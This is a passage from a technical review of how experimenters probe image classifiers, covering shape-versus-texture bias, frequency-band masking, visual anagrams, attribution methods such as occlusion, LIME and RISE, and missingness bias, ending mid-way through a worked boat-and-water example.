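The images themselves may favour texture, because style transfer covers the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this by turning the background white and then gradually restoring it. The share of images that ResNet-50 assigned to the texture category rose linearly with the amount of background restored. A published shape bias therefore measures the network's preference at only one level of texture. Many of the textures are also unclear to people. Kim and colleagues measured agreement among 88 participants on a scale where 0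 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures.

### Taking a cue away

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) first ran their own cue-conflict experiment. They filled 40 object silhouettes with the texture of a different object, left the background plain, and showed them to VGG-19. Its top label matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for 31. The shape-bias formula would give 56%, but from only nine images. Comparing the scores for the shape and texture classes uses all 40 images, and the texture class scored higher in 23 of them and the shape class in 17. But some of these scores were tiny. An aeroplane silhouette filled with otter fur scored 0.000002 for "airplane", far below the 0.001 that each class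 would get if the scores were spread evenly.

The other experiments removed the usual surface instead of replacing it with another category's. People easily recognised nearly all of the resulting pictures. VGG-19 had the right category among its top five answers for only two of 20 glass figurines and two of 40 outline drawings. It did better on black silhouettes, with 20 of 40, but the count fell to nine when the silhouettes were red and seven when they were white on black. The shapes were the same in all three versions, so colour affected the answers. All these pictures are unlike the training photographs, so a failure on outlines does not prove that the network ignores outlines in photographs.

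In the most informative experiment, Baker and colleagues made two altered versions of six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised. For one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. For the other they kept the overall shape but made its edge jagged.

| | Parts rearranged | Edge made jagged |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, right category in top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
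| People, after one second | 23% | 92% |

They concluded that such networks use local pieces of contour but have no access to an object's overall shape. Six silhouettes and one network are limited evidence for such a general claim. The jagged edge is also a cue in itself, and VGG-19 often answered with curly-haired dogs. Still, it is hard to see how a network that relied on overall shape could pass the first test and fail the second.

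In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one cue at a time in photographs of the same 16 categories, then divided the accuracy on the altered photographs by the accuracy on the originals. To suppress overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from a list of names rather than icons, which might have encouraged them to go by shape.

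| Share of accuracy kept (%) | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
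| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also concluded that better training can greatly reduce the dependence on local shape. The comparison between observers is sound because all of them saw the same pictures. Comparing the columns is riskier because the manipulations were not equally strong. On the study's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so part of the larger loss in the second column may reflect a larger change to the images. Shuffling also creates new edges between the tiles, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

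The same tests gave different results on other kinds of images. ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to the loss of texture, and most of those trained on medical images lost a great deal of accuracy when colour was removed. Fields and residential areas are hard to tell apart by their outlines, so the texture result is consistent with networks learning whichever cue is useful in their training data.

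### Why a preferred cue may not be a necessary one

Cue-conflict tests measure which cue determines the classifier's answer when two cues point to different categories, while removal tests measure how much accuracy depends on each cue. One result may not predict the other, even in a very simple classifier. Suppose shape and texture each add a fixed amount to the raw score of the category they point to, and an unrelated category always has a raw score of 2.

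| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score from shape | 3 | 1.5 |
| Raw score from texture | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary photograph | 7, right | 2.5, right |
| Texture removed | 3, right | 1.5, wrong |
| Shape removed | 4, right | 1, wrong |
| Cue conflict | texture wins, 4 to 3 | neither cue reaches 2 |

When shape and texture conflict, Network A always chooses the texture's class. But it can do without texture, because removing it lowers the log-odds of the label without changing the label. Network B needs both cues, but its answers to cue-conflict images never match either one, so the shape-bias calculation excludes them all.

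The result also depends on how the experimenter removes a cue. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of photographs with that of a painting, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's top-five accuracy fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. The tasks differed, and the new texture may itself cause errors, so the true dependence on texture probably lies between these figures.

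Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has its own outline. Burgert and colleagues would call those outlines local shape. Either way, the evidence is local, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle. This fits the results for BagNets, which classify from small squares and ignore how the squares are arranged. The older claim that standard CNNs rely heavily on local evidence is therefore much better supported than the claim that this evidence is specifically texture.

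### Noise at one scale of detail

Critical band masking measures how fine the useful detail is, which neither of these designs does. The experimenter adds noise in one band of spatial frequencies and measures how much an observer can tolerate. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. Low frequencies carry coarse forms and high frequencies carry fine detail. If a little noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer is sensitive to that band.

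Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested 14 people and 76 networks with this method, including CNNs and vision transformers. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 20%, so that the added noise would not push pixels past pure black or white. They used four noise strengths and seven frequency bands, each one octave wide, so a band's highest frequency was twice its lowest. The people had unlimited time to answer. For the networks, they averaged the class scores of the ImageNet labels within each of the 16 categories and took the highest average as the network's answer, so the test used only outputs.

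For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results. This curve is the observer's channel. Its width, in octaves, is the distance between the two points at half its height:

width = 2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.35σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the fitted curve. The human channel was 1.00 octave wide. The networks ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training (training on pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool the network). In terms of frequency, a channel of 2.30 octaves spans a factor of about 5 and one of 5.98 octaves a factor of about 63, which is almost the whole range tested. Noise at very coarse or very fine scales, which barely affected people, therefore disrupted the networks.

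However, the widths may exaggerate the difference. Before fitting the curve, Subramanian and colleagues converted the thresholds to a scale from 0 to 4, on which each step up means that half as much noise reduces accuracy to 50%. They set thresholds above the strongest noise to 0. The table shows an invented observer before and after its noise tolerance halves in every band.

| Distance from the most sensitive band (octaves) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Width at half height |
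|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original observer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 octaves |
| Tolerance halved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 octaves |
| Tolerance halved again | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 octaves |

All three observers have the same relative sensitivity to the different bands, but the channel appears wider for observers that noise disrupts more overall. Some of the gap between people and networks could therefore reflect the networks' general weakness with noise. Training on noise can greatly reduce that weakness, as Jang and colleagues found with VGG-19.

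Masking also differs from removing a band of frequencies. Noise at a scale the network does not need might still cause errors, because the noise imitates a feature or is unfamiliar. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results in people. A study of which scale a network needs should use both.

Across the 76 networks, those with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and channel width explained 29% of the variation. However, adversarial training widened the channel, and Kim and colleagues found that it also raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images. This counts against a simple causal link in which wide channels produce texture bias.

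### Contrast sensitivity and the choice of read-out

The contrast sensitivity function is a classic measure in human vision of how faint a striped pattern can be before a person stops seeing it. It plots 1 divided by this threshold contrast against the spatial frequency of the stripes. For its contrast curves, PsyPhy instead changed the contrast of whole photographs and recorded whether the object's label stayed the same.

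An ImageNet classifier has no output for whether stripes are visible, so the experimenter has to choose a read-out, a rule that turns the network's activity into an answer. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) describe several options in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*. The experimenter can train a small classifier on an internal layer to detect the stripes, or measure the distance between the layer's responses to two stimuli and treat a large distance as a visible difference. Both methods go beyond black-box probing because they use the network's internal responses.

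The choice of how to measure a network's response can determine the result. Suppose one unit in a layer responds to fine stripes. Multiplying its output by ten and dividing the weights that receive it by ten leaves all the class scores unchanged. But a distance measured at that layer would suggest much greater sensitivity to fine stripes. A trained read-out, like the add-on that recovered location from a network's activations, may detect information the network never uses. Vila-Tomás and colleagues point out that the retina contains all the information needed for visual tasks, but nobody would call it a good model of the rest of the visual brain.

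The article's own test covers ten properties of early human vision, including sensitivity to contrast in brightness and in colour. It was run on three models, none of them an object classifier. One had parameters taken from measurements on people. Another, PerceptNet, was trained to predict how visible people find image distortions, and the third combined PerceptNet's encoder with training to divide pictures into regions. For contrast sensitivity, the test used six read-outs at every layer. The model with measured parameters behaved most like people. The article dates from January 2026 but reproduces a talk from 2022, and it does not show how today's classifiers would do.

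Critical band masking avoids the read-out problem because naming the object is already the classifier's task. However, it measures how noise interferes with recognition, not whether the network can detect a pattern by itself.

### What has changed with newer networks

Baker and colleagues' conclusion about overall shape no longer holds for every network. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so it cannot succeed by identifying the pieces alone. With nine categories, guessing would succeed for about one pair in 81.

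Among 86 networks, ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and BagNets between 1.4% and 5.5%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one of the same size from SigLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, scored 77.8%. The two transformers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (76.35% and 74.96%). DINOv2, which learns without labels, also did well, and the best networks came close to people. Some newer networks can therefore use overall shape, and the training seems to matter more than the switch to transformers. The published scores are all consistent with a set of 72 pairs. If the set is that size, each pair is worth 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between networks mean little.

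The anagram score can be computed from a network's outputs alone, but Doshi and colleagues had to intervene inside the networks to find out how they solve the task. They blocked some of the connections between different parts of the picture. In DINOv2, the score fell sharply when each part could connect only to its close neighbours in the middle layers, which suggests that the network combines evidence from distant parts of the picture.

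Shape bias is a poor predictor of anagram scores, accounting for only about 41% of their variation. Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias in 2018, had little or no effect on the scores. A network can evidently learn to disregard texture without learning how an object's parts fit together.

Researchers who repeat the original test still find a preference for texture. Kim and colleagues found that a baseline ResNet-50 chose texture in 77% of the answers that matched either cue, close to the earlier 77.9%. On their set of one-cue pictures, the figure was 49%. These pictures produce far fewer failures, but they use different categories for the two cues (clocks and hourglasses for shape, strawberries and corals for texture), so the balance between the cues also depends on how easy those categories are to recognize.

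Results for large transformers depend on the test too. Kim and colleagues added a final layer trained on ImageNet to OpenCLIP and DINOv2 and tested the resulting labels. Tests with one-cue pictures indicated a preference for shape in all the models. Tests with the older cue-conflict images indicated the same preference in DINOv2, but no clear preference across the OpenCLIP models. In Burgert and colleagues' removal experiment, the CLIP transformer matched people most closely, keeping 75.8% of its accuracy without local shape, compared with 76.3% for people. The ordinary vision transformer performed much like a ResNet-50 with modern training, which is further evidence that architecture alone does not explain the difference.

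*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that models that answer questions about pictures do not simply inherit their preference for shape or texture from the part that processes the picture. In some of these models, changing the prompt could noticeably shift the preference without retraining. A shape bias reported for such a model therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it.

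In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (July 2026), de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues asked 51 people to pick the odd one out of three briefly shown textures. They did not give the networks this task, but read internal features from every layer of VGG-19 and three transformers (CLIP, DINO-v2 and iGPT), and measured whether textures that were close together in one set of features were also close in another. The transformers' features predicted the human results better than VGG-19's did. The study examined how the networks represent textures, not whether they use texture to name an object. It also cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because it included only one CNN, which was trained differently from the transformers.

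## Can input changes show why one image was or was not recognised?

To find out why a network labelled one particular photograph "school bus", an experimenter can change parts of the photograph and record the network's answers. A shape bias cannot explain that label because it summarises answers to many images. The experiment usually produces an attribution map, which assigns each region of the image a share in the network's answer. Several methods can produce such a map, and their results can differ for the same network and photograph.

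### Covering one region at a time

The simplest method is occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied to deep networks in 2014. As Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe it, the experimenter slides a grey square across the picture and records the change in the prediction at each position. If f_c(x) is the class score of category c for picture x, then

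importance of region R = f_c(x) − f_c(x with R covered)

Testing a picture divided into a 14-by-14 grid takes only 197 runs of the network, one with the picture intact and one with each cell covered.

A region of an image can have negative importance, meaning that altering it raises the category's score. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) altered a box around the rear bumper of a truck, and the score for the truck's category rose from 0.717 to 0.850. As with any class score, the change does not show whether the bumper had counted against that category or in favour of a rival.

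Occlusion can show causation, although Ayyar and colleagues warn that methods of this kind find only correlations between input and output. The experimenter changes the pixels and keeps the network the same, so the change in pixels must have caused any change in the score. But covering a region both removes the original content and adds a grey square, and either could be responsible.

### Covering many regions at random

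LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides several regions at a time. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, set out the steps. They divide the picture into regions, make 1,000 copies with a random set of regions hidden in each, and run all the copies through the network. They then fit a linear formula to the results:

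raw score of category c ≈ w_0 + w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + … + w_nz_n

Here z_j is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, and w_j is the importance of region j. An experimenter who has only class scores can fit the log-odds instead. The formula describes the network's behaviour only for altered copies of this one picture. According to Ayyar and colleagues, Ribeiro's group used LIME to show that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the presence of snow.

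RISE, a 2018 method by Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko, skips the fitting. It averages the class score over all the random masks that leave a given pixel visible:

importance of pixel u = Σ f_c(x seen through M_i) · M_i(u) / Σ M_i(u)

M_i(u) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel u visible and 0 if the mask hides it. The formula is nearly the same as the bubbles formula, but it uses the class score of a single picture instead of right and wrong answers.

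Both methods use scores, but *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019) describes one that needs only labels. It borrows a technique from programmers, who find the faulty line in a program by running many tests and looking for lines that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. Sun and colleagues made 2,000 copies of a picture with random pixels hidden, and treated a copy as a failed test if its label differed from the original's. If a copy kept its label, they hid more pixels in the next one, and if the label changed, they hid fewer, which kept the two outcomes roughly in balance.

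They then ranked the pixels with four standard formulas. One of these, named after Ochiai, is

score = C_h / √[(C_h + C_v)(C_h + K_h)]

C_h and C_v are the numbers of copies whose label changed when the pixel was hidden and visible, respectively, and K_h is the number whose label stayed the same when the pixel was hidden. Suppose that 50 of 100 copies change their label. A decisive pixel that is hidden in 45 of those and in 5 of the others scores 0.9, while a pixel with no effect, hidden in half of each group, scores 0.5. The paper's printed definitions swap "hidden" and "visible", which would give the decisive pixel 0.1 and put it at the bottom of the ranking. This is presumably a mistake in the text, since the published results make sense only with the definitions given here.

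The last step starts from a blank picture and adds pixels in ranked order until the original label returns. With this method, VGG-16 needed at most 10% of the pixels for nearly 40% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With the next best method, that was true of about half as many photographs. In one photograph that the network Xception correctly labelled "cowboy hat", the pixels it needed showed the face rather than the hat.

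### Searching for the smallest deletion

Instead of testing random masks, Fong and Vedaldi search for the best one. Their mask m gives each pixel u a value between 0 (fully altered) and 1 (unchanged), and the search minimises

λ · Σ [1 − m(u)] + f_c(x altered by m)

The first term penalises altering pixels, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The result is a small deletion that sharply lowers the class score. A second version minimises λ · Σ m(u) − f_c(x altered by m) to find a small part of the image that preserves the score.

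Each of the search's 300 steps requires the gradient, the slope of the class score with respect to every value in the mask. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, so this isn't strictly black-box probing, despite the paper's title. One could estimate the gradient from outputs alone by nudging each value in turn. For the 28-by-28 mask that Fong and Vedaldi used with GoogLeNet, this would take 785 runs of the network per step, or about 235,000 for one image.

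A search this powerful can also find ways to fool the network. In one case, the mask formed fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the cup, though it was still in plain view. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by using a coarse, smooth mask and shifting it slightly at random during the search. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the improved mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They checked this by altering each object by hand, and the spoon did matter more. They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the pictures they examined.

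| Method | What the experimenter changes | What the network must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One region at a time | Class scores |
| LIME | Random sets of regions | Raw scores or class scores |
| RISE | Random masks | Class scores |
| Fault localization | Random sets of pixels | Labels |
| Deletion search | One mask, improved step by step | Class scores and gradients |

### When either of two regions is enough

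A region is *sufficient* if the classifier still gives the image the same label when everything else is hidden, and *necessary* if the classifier changes the label when only that region is hidden. A region can have either property without the other.

In a hypothetical photograph of a bus, only the front (region A) and the side (region B) affect the answer. One network recognises the bus when at least one region is visible, and another only when both are. Each network's log-odds for "bus" are 3 when its condition is met and −3 when it isn't. The values in the table are based on the assumptions that LIME and RISE hide each region half of the time, and that LIME fits log-odds without a penalty.

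| | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Class score, whole picture | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Class score, A hidden | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Class score, B hidden | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Class score, A and B hidden | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Drop in log-odds when A is covered | 0 | 6 |
| LIME's weight for A | 3 | 3 |
| RISE's value for A, minus its value for an irrelevant region | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Smallest deletion that removes the label | A and B together | A alone, or B alone |
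| Smallest part that keeps the label | A alone, or B alone | A and B together |

For the network that needs only one region, occlusion wrongly makes it look as if neither matters. LIME and RISE give both regions credit, but they produce the same map for this network as for the one that needs both. LIME's weight for region A is the average log-odds with A visible minus the average with A hidden. This is 3 − 0 for the first network and 0 − (−3) for the second, so the weight is 3 for both. Read as the effect of hiding A, that weight is wrong for both networks, because the log-odds actually drop by 0 in the first and by 6 in the second.

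Hiding regions in pairs would reveal the difference. A 14-by-14 grid has 19,110 pairs of cells, which is manageable, but about 1.2 million sets of three. Sun and colleagues note that finding an exact smallest sufficient set is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it. They also note that one picture can have several such sets. A method that returns only one shows one way the network could have reached its answer.

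### The smallest recognisable crop

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) tested how small a region can be and still be sufficient for people to recognise an object. They cropped pictures or reduced their resolution in small steps until most viewers could no longer name the object. The last recognisable version is a minimal image, and one further step often made recognition drop sharply. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, report that this drop averaged 0.71 for people, where 1 would mean that everyone recognised one version and nobody recognised the next. For the computer models of the time, tested on the same crops, the drop was 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that are critical for recognition and that the models lacked.

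The comparison was unequal because the crops came from a search for the limits of human recognition. Funke and colleagues ran a similar search for BagNet-33, a network that classifies from small squares, and found an average drop of 0.99 on the crops at its own limit. The exact size of this drop depends on the scale of the raw scores, but the result refutes the claim that machines lack such sharp limits, since networks do reach them, though at different crops than people do.

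Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, searched much more exhaustively. They took 500 ImageNet photographs, cut out every square of a given size, and enlarged each square to fill the network's input. They called a square fragile if moving it by one pixel, or making it two pixels narrower, turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. For squares a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, almost 8% were fragile for ResNet under at least one way of shrinking them. For squares 80% as wide, the figure was still almost 2%.

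The sensitivity to location described earlier does not fully explain this, because a crop's content also changes when it moves. Some pixels leave at one edge and new ones enter at the other. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, 75% of one-pixel moves changed the label for 12-pixel pictures on a black background. Pooling over the whole picture reduced this to 10%, but with crops of the same width, about 65% were still fragile.

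Srivastava and colleagues also showed people 40 of the pairs. Human accuracy differed by an average of 14.5 percentage points within a pair, compared with 56 points for the networks' confidence. This time the pictures came from the limits of what the networks could recognise, so a smaller effect in people is expected.

### Confident answers from scattered pixels

The pixels in a sufficient set can be scattered across the picture. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the fewest pixels, anywhere in the picture, that keep the class score above a threshold when all the others are replaced by an average value. Their procedure repeatedly removes the pixel whose removal lowers the score least. It needs only class scores, but it runs the classifier about half a million times for a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels.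 A picture of 224 by 224 pixels would need more than a billion runs, so for ImageNet they used gradients to remove many pixels at once.

On CIFAR-10, the networks needed fewer than 5% of the pixels on average to give an answer with a score of at least 0.99. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed about 9% for a score of 0.9. The remaining pixels were often not on the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Four people tried to classify CIFAR-10 images reduced to 5% of their pixels and were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

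Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, and argue that the networks have learned real statistical patterns that people cannot see. Their main evidence is that new networks can learn from the selected pixels alone. A ResNet-18 trained and tested only on the selected 5% of pixels was 94.96% accurate, compared with 95.17% for whole pictures. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was only 51.27%.

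This control doesn't exclude another explanation. The original network chose the pixels to support the label it had predicted, and that label was right about 95% of the time. The *positions* of the surviving pixels may therefore encode the answer, whatever their colours. A new network could learn this code, which random pixels do not contain. A separately trained ResNet-18 that had learned from whole pictures was only 25.8% accurate on the remnants, which fits this idea quite well. One could test the idea by painting all the surviving pixels white and training a network on the result. If it still did well, much of the information would lie in which pixels were selected.

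The experiment shows that these few pixels are sufficient for this network, but the network may still have used the pizza in the whole photograph. Carter and colleagues found that two versions of their search gave different sufficient sets for CIFAR-10 networks, so the pizza could belong to another sufficient set.

### Why was an object missed?

For a failure, the natural question is which change would have made the network recognise the object. If t is the correct category and x′ the changed picture, the change works when

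o_t(x′) > o_j(x′) for every other category j

where o is a raw score. Many changes can satisfy this. The following invented photograph shows a taxi that the network labels "minivan".

| Change to the photograph | Raw score for "cab" | Raw score for "minivan" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 6.0 | minivan |
| Sharpen it | 6.5 | 6.2 | cab |
| Cover a van in the background | 5.0 | 4.2 | cab |
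| Shift it by one pixel | 5.6 | 5.5 | cab |
| Paste in a second taxi sign | 7.5 | 6.0 | cab |

One could blame the blur, the van or the exact framing, since fixing any one of them would have corrected the label. Pasting in the sign shows only that more evidence for a taxi can outweigh the evidence for a minivan, not that anything was wrong with the photograph. Choosing the smallest repair doesn't settle which fault to blame, because which repair is smallest depends on whether size means the number of pixels changed, the total change in brightness or something else. In a harder case, correcting the label might require fixing both the blur and the van, and an experimenter who tried one repair at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the error.

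Small changes to an image often correct a real network's mistakes by accident. Srivastava and colleagues found that such changes to a crop turned wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse. The two must nearly balance if the change leaves overall accuracy about the same. A network may miss an object that it would recognise after a one-pixel change, even when the picture has no meaningful defect.

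Fong and Vedaldi added faint noise to 5,000 photographs to make a network misclassify them, so they knew the origin of each failure. They then searched for masks that would suppress the wrong label. Applying the masks restored the network's original label for 40.64% of the photographs. Even in this experiment the cause is not fully established, because blurring a region removes both the added noise and the picture's own detail.

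### What goes in the hole?

Methods that hide part of an image must replace the hidden pixels with something, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a network recognises ships partly by the blue water around them. Blurring the water leaves it blue, so the score might hardly change. Painting it black removes the colour and adds a hard edge. A program that fills gaps with plausible content would probably add more water. Depending on the test, an experimenter could conclude that the water matters a little, a lot or not at all.

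The filling that replaces part of an image may also count as evidence for a different label. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels. With half of each picture blacked out, ResNet-50's labels shifted towards a few unrelated categories such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The labels changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least prominent regions first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels were largely unrelated to what was still visible.

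Using an average colour or random colours instead of black gave much the same result. Blur reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly tell what was in a completely blurred picture, so some of the information meant to be missing was still there. The bias was also smaller with very large squares.

Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different filling colours and compared the most important regions in each pair of maps. These regions agreed hardly more than randomly selected ones would. A single LIME map of such a network, made with one colour, is therefore weak evidence about why the network gave its answer.

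With a vision transformer, an experimenter can remove parts of a picture without filling them in. The network turns each tile of the picture into a separate list of numbers, called a token, and the experimenter can leave some tokens out. Jain and colleagues found that a small transformer then usually gave the same label or a related one. Its LIME maps could not depend on the filling colour, because nothing was filled in. Blacking out pixels also did less harm to the transformer than to ResNet-50. But leaving out tokens requires access to the inside of the network.

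Another remedy is to train the network on pictures with missing squares, which greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50. But retraining produces a different network, so what explains its answer may not explain the original network's answer.

### Correcting the output or painting a better filling

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that works from the outputs. In one of their examples, a network that had found a tumour in a brain scan switched to "healthy" when black squares covered other parts of the scan. Their method, MCal, replaces the raw scores z with

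corrected scores = Wz + b

The correction sets the table of numbers W and the list b so that the corrected answers for masked pictures match the network's labels for the intact ones. With this correction, LIME and a related method, SHAP, scored better on brain scans by the researchers' measure, which tests whether the top-ranked regions are enough to maintain the original confidence.

MCal takes little compute and suits black-box experiments, but it corrects an average tendency and may not correct the output for a particular image. It is trained to predict the original label even when the mask covers the tumour. When a classifier has two categories and the experimenter sees only class scores, the correction turns the log-odds L into aL + b, where a and b are constants. If LIME fits the log-odds, this multiplies all its weights by a, so it cannot change the ranking of the regions when a is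 positive. MCal is less restricted when there are more categories or when it uses separate corrections for different amounts of masking.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make the filling look natural. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) keeps LIME's procedure but replaces the default filling, the average colour of the hidden region, with content from an image-completion program called LaMa. In principle, the aim is to estimate

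average of f_c(x with R replaced by r), over plausible contents r given the rest of the picture

Filling the hidden region with plausible content avoids black squares, but it changes what the experiment tests. If a dog's body is still visible, the most plausible content for a hidden head is another dog's head. The score would then stay high even if the original head had been decisive.

Telling the generator what to paint avoids that problem, but the new content can itself change the model's answer. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) has a generator repaint the supposedly important regions to resemble the classifier's second choice. It repaints at most 50% of the picture, because beyond that the generator often just adds an object of the second category. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures,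 rejects blur because it can preserve a region's meaning and flat colour because it adds a new one. It has a second model list things that should or should not appear in the region to make the correct answer false, and a generator paints accordingly. A changed answer then shows only that the region *could* hold something decisive. An empty patch of grass that had no effect on the original answer would pass this test if painting a dog on it changed the answer.

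Other researchers treat the filling as a variable to study. *Hide and Seek* (2026) selects the alteration that best matches the concept under test. One option is a change of hue, which alters a region's colour but not its structure. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared attribution methods on a detector of AI-generated pictures. Switching the filling from blur to an average colour changed how the methods ranked, but the differences between them were within the margin of error with both fillings.

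## How can an explanation drawn from responses be tested?

An attribution map can look convincing and still misrepresent the network. To test it, a researcher has to work out what result would count against it. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) argue that psychologists know how to do this because they have spent 150 years using experiments to explain another black box, the human mind.

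### Rival hypotheses

Under one proposal, a researcher states a hypothesis before the experiment, lists other explanations for the same behaviour, and designs conditions in which these explanations predict different results. The researcher becomes more confident in the hypothesis as the other explanations fail to predict the results. Engineers more often build a network that scores higher on a benchmark and conclude that they understand why, although the improvement may have nothing to do with their new idea.

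Taylor and Taylor are also wary of maps made with occlusion or LIME. These methods change the picture, but the researcher decides what the highlighted pixels mean only after seeing them, which invites confirmation bias. In a picture of a puppy doing taxes, LIME's map for the label "toilet tissue" covered a long receipt, which looks like toilet paper. It also covered much of the puppy's head, which Taylor and Taylor expect most people to ignore. For a pug wrapped in a blanket, LIME highlighted the same area for "bath towel" and "three-toed sloth".

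One proposed programme has four steps: document how behaviour varies, infer the cause, find the conditions under which the behaviour stops, and alter the network to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The proposal cites the cue-conflict images as an example of the second step and PsyPhy as an example of the third. The fourth step usually requires more than black-box probing.

One experiment tested an explanation of PilotNet, a program from the chip company NVIDIA that turns pictures of the road into steering angles. A map highlighted certain pixels in the pictures, which suggested that PilotNet steered by contours on the ground. To test this, its developers shifted the highlighted pixels, all the other pixels, or the whole picture. Shifting the highlighted pixels changed the steering about as much as shifting the whole picture, while shifting the other pixels had little effect.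 The experiment could have shown that the map was wrong, but it tested only where the evidence was. Describing that evidence as contours was still an interpretation.

Taylor and Taylor claim that experiments can reveal a network's structure. They timed MSDNet, a network that can stop early when a picture is easy, and found five plateaus in its response times. They correctly inferred that it had exactly five stopping points, but a program that sent each picture to one of five separate networks of different sizes could produce the same plateaus.

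### A worked example: boats and water

Suppose a map for a photograph of a boat highlights the water, and a researcher suspects that the classifier recognises boats by the water. The suspicion is reasonable, because many of the misleading cues classifiers learn are in the background, as Roder and Schweighofer (2026) note in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*.

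In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher takes 400 new photographs that the classifier correctly labels "boat", cuts out each boat, and pastes it in the same position onto four other backgrounds, including blue water and concrete. Blue water is the control because it involves the same cutting and pasting as concrete but keeps the cue being tested.

The researcher also commits in advance to the prediction that, averaged over the two colours, boats will keep their label at least 10 percentage points more often on water than on concrete.

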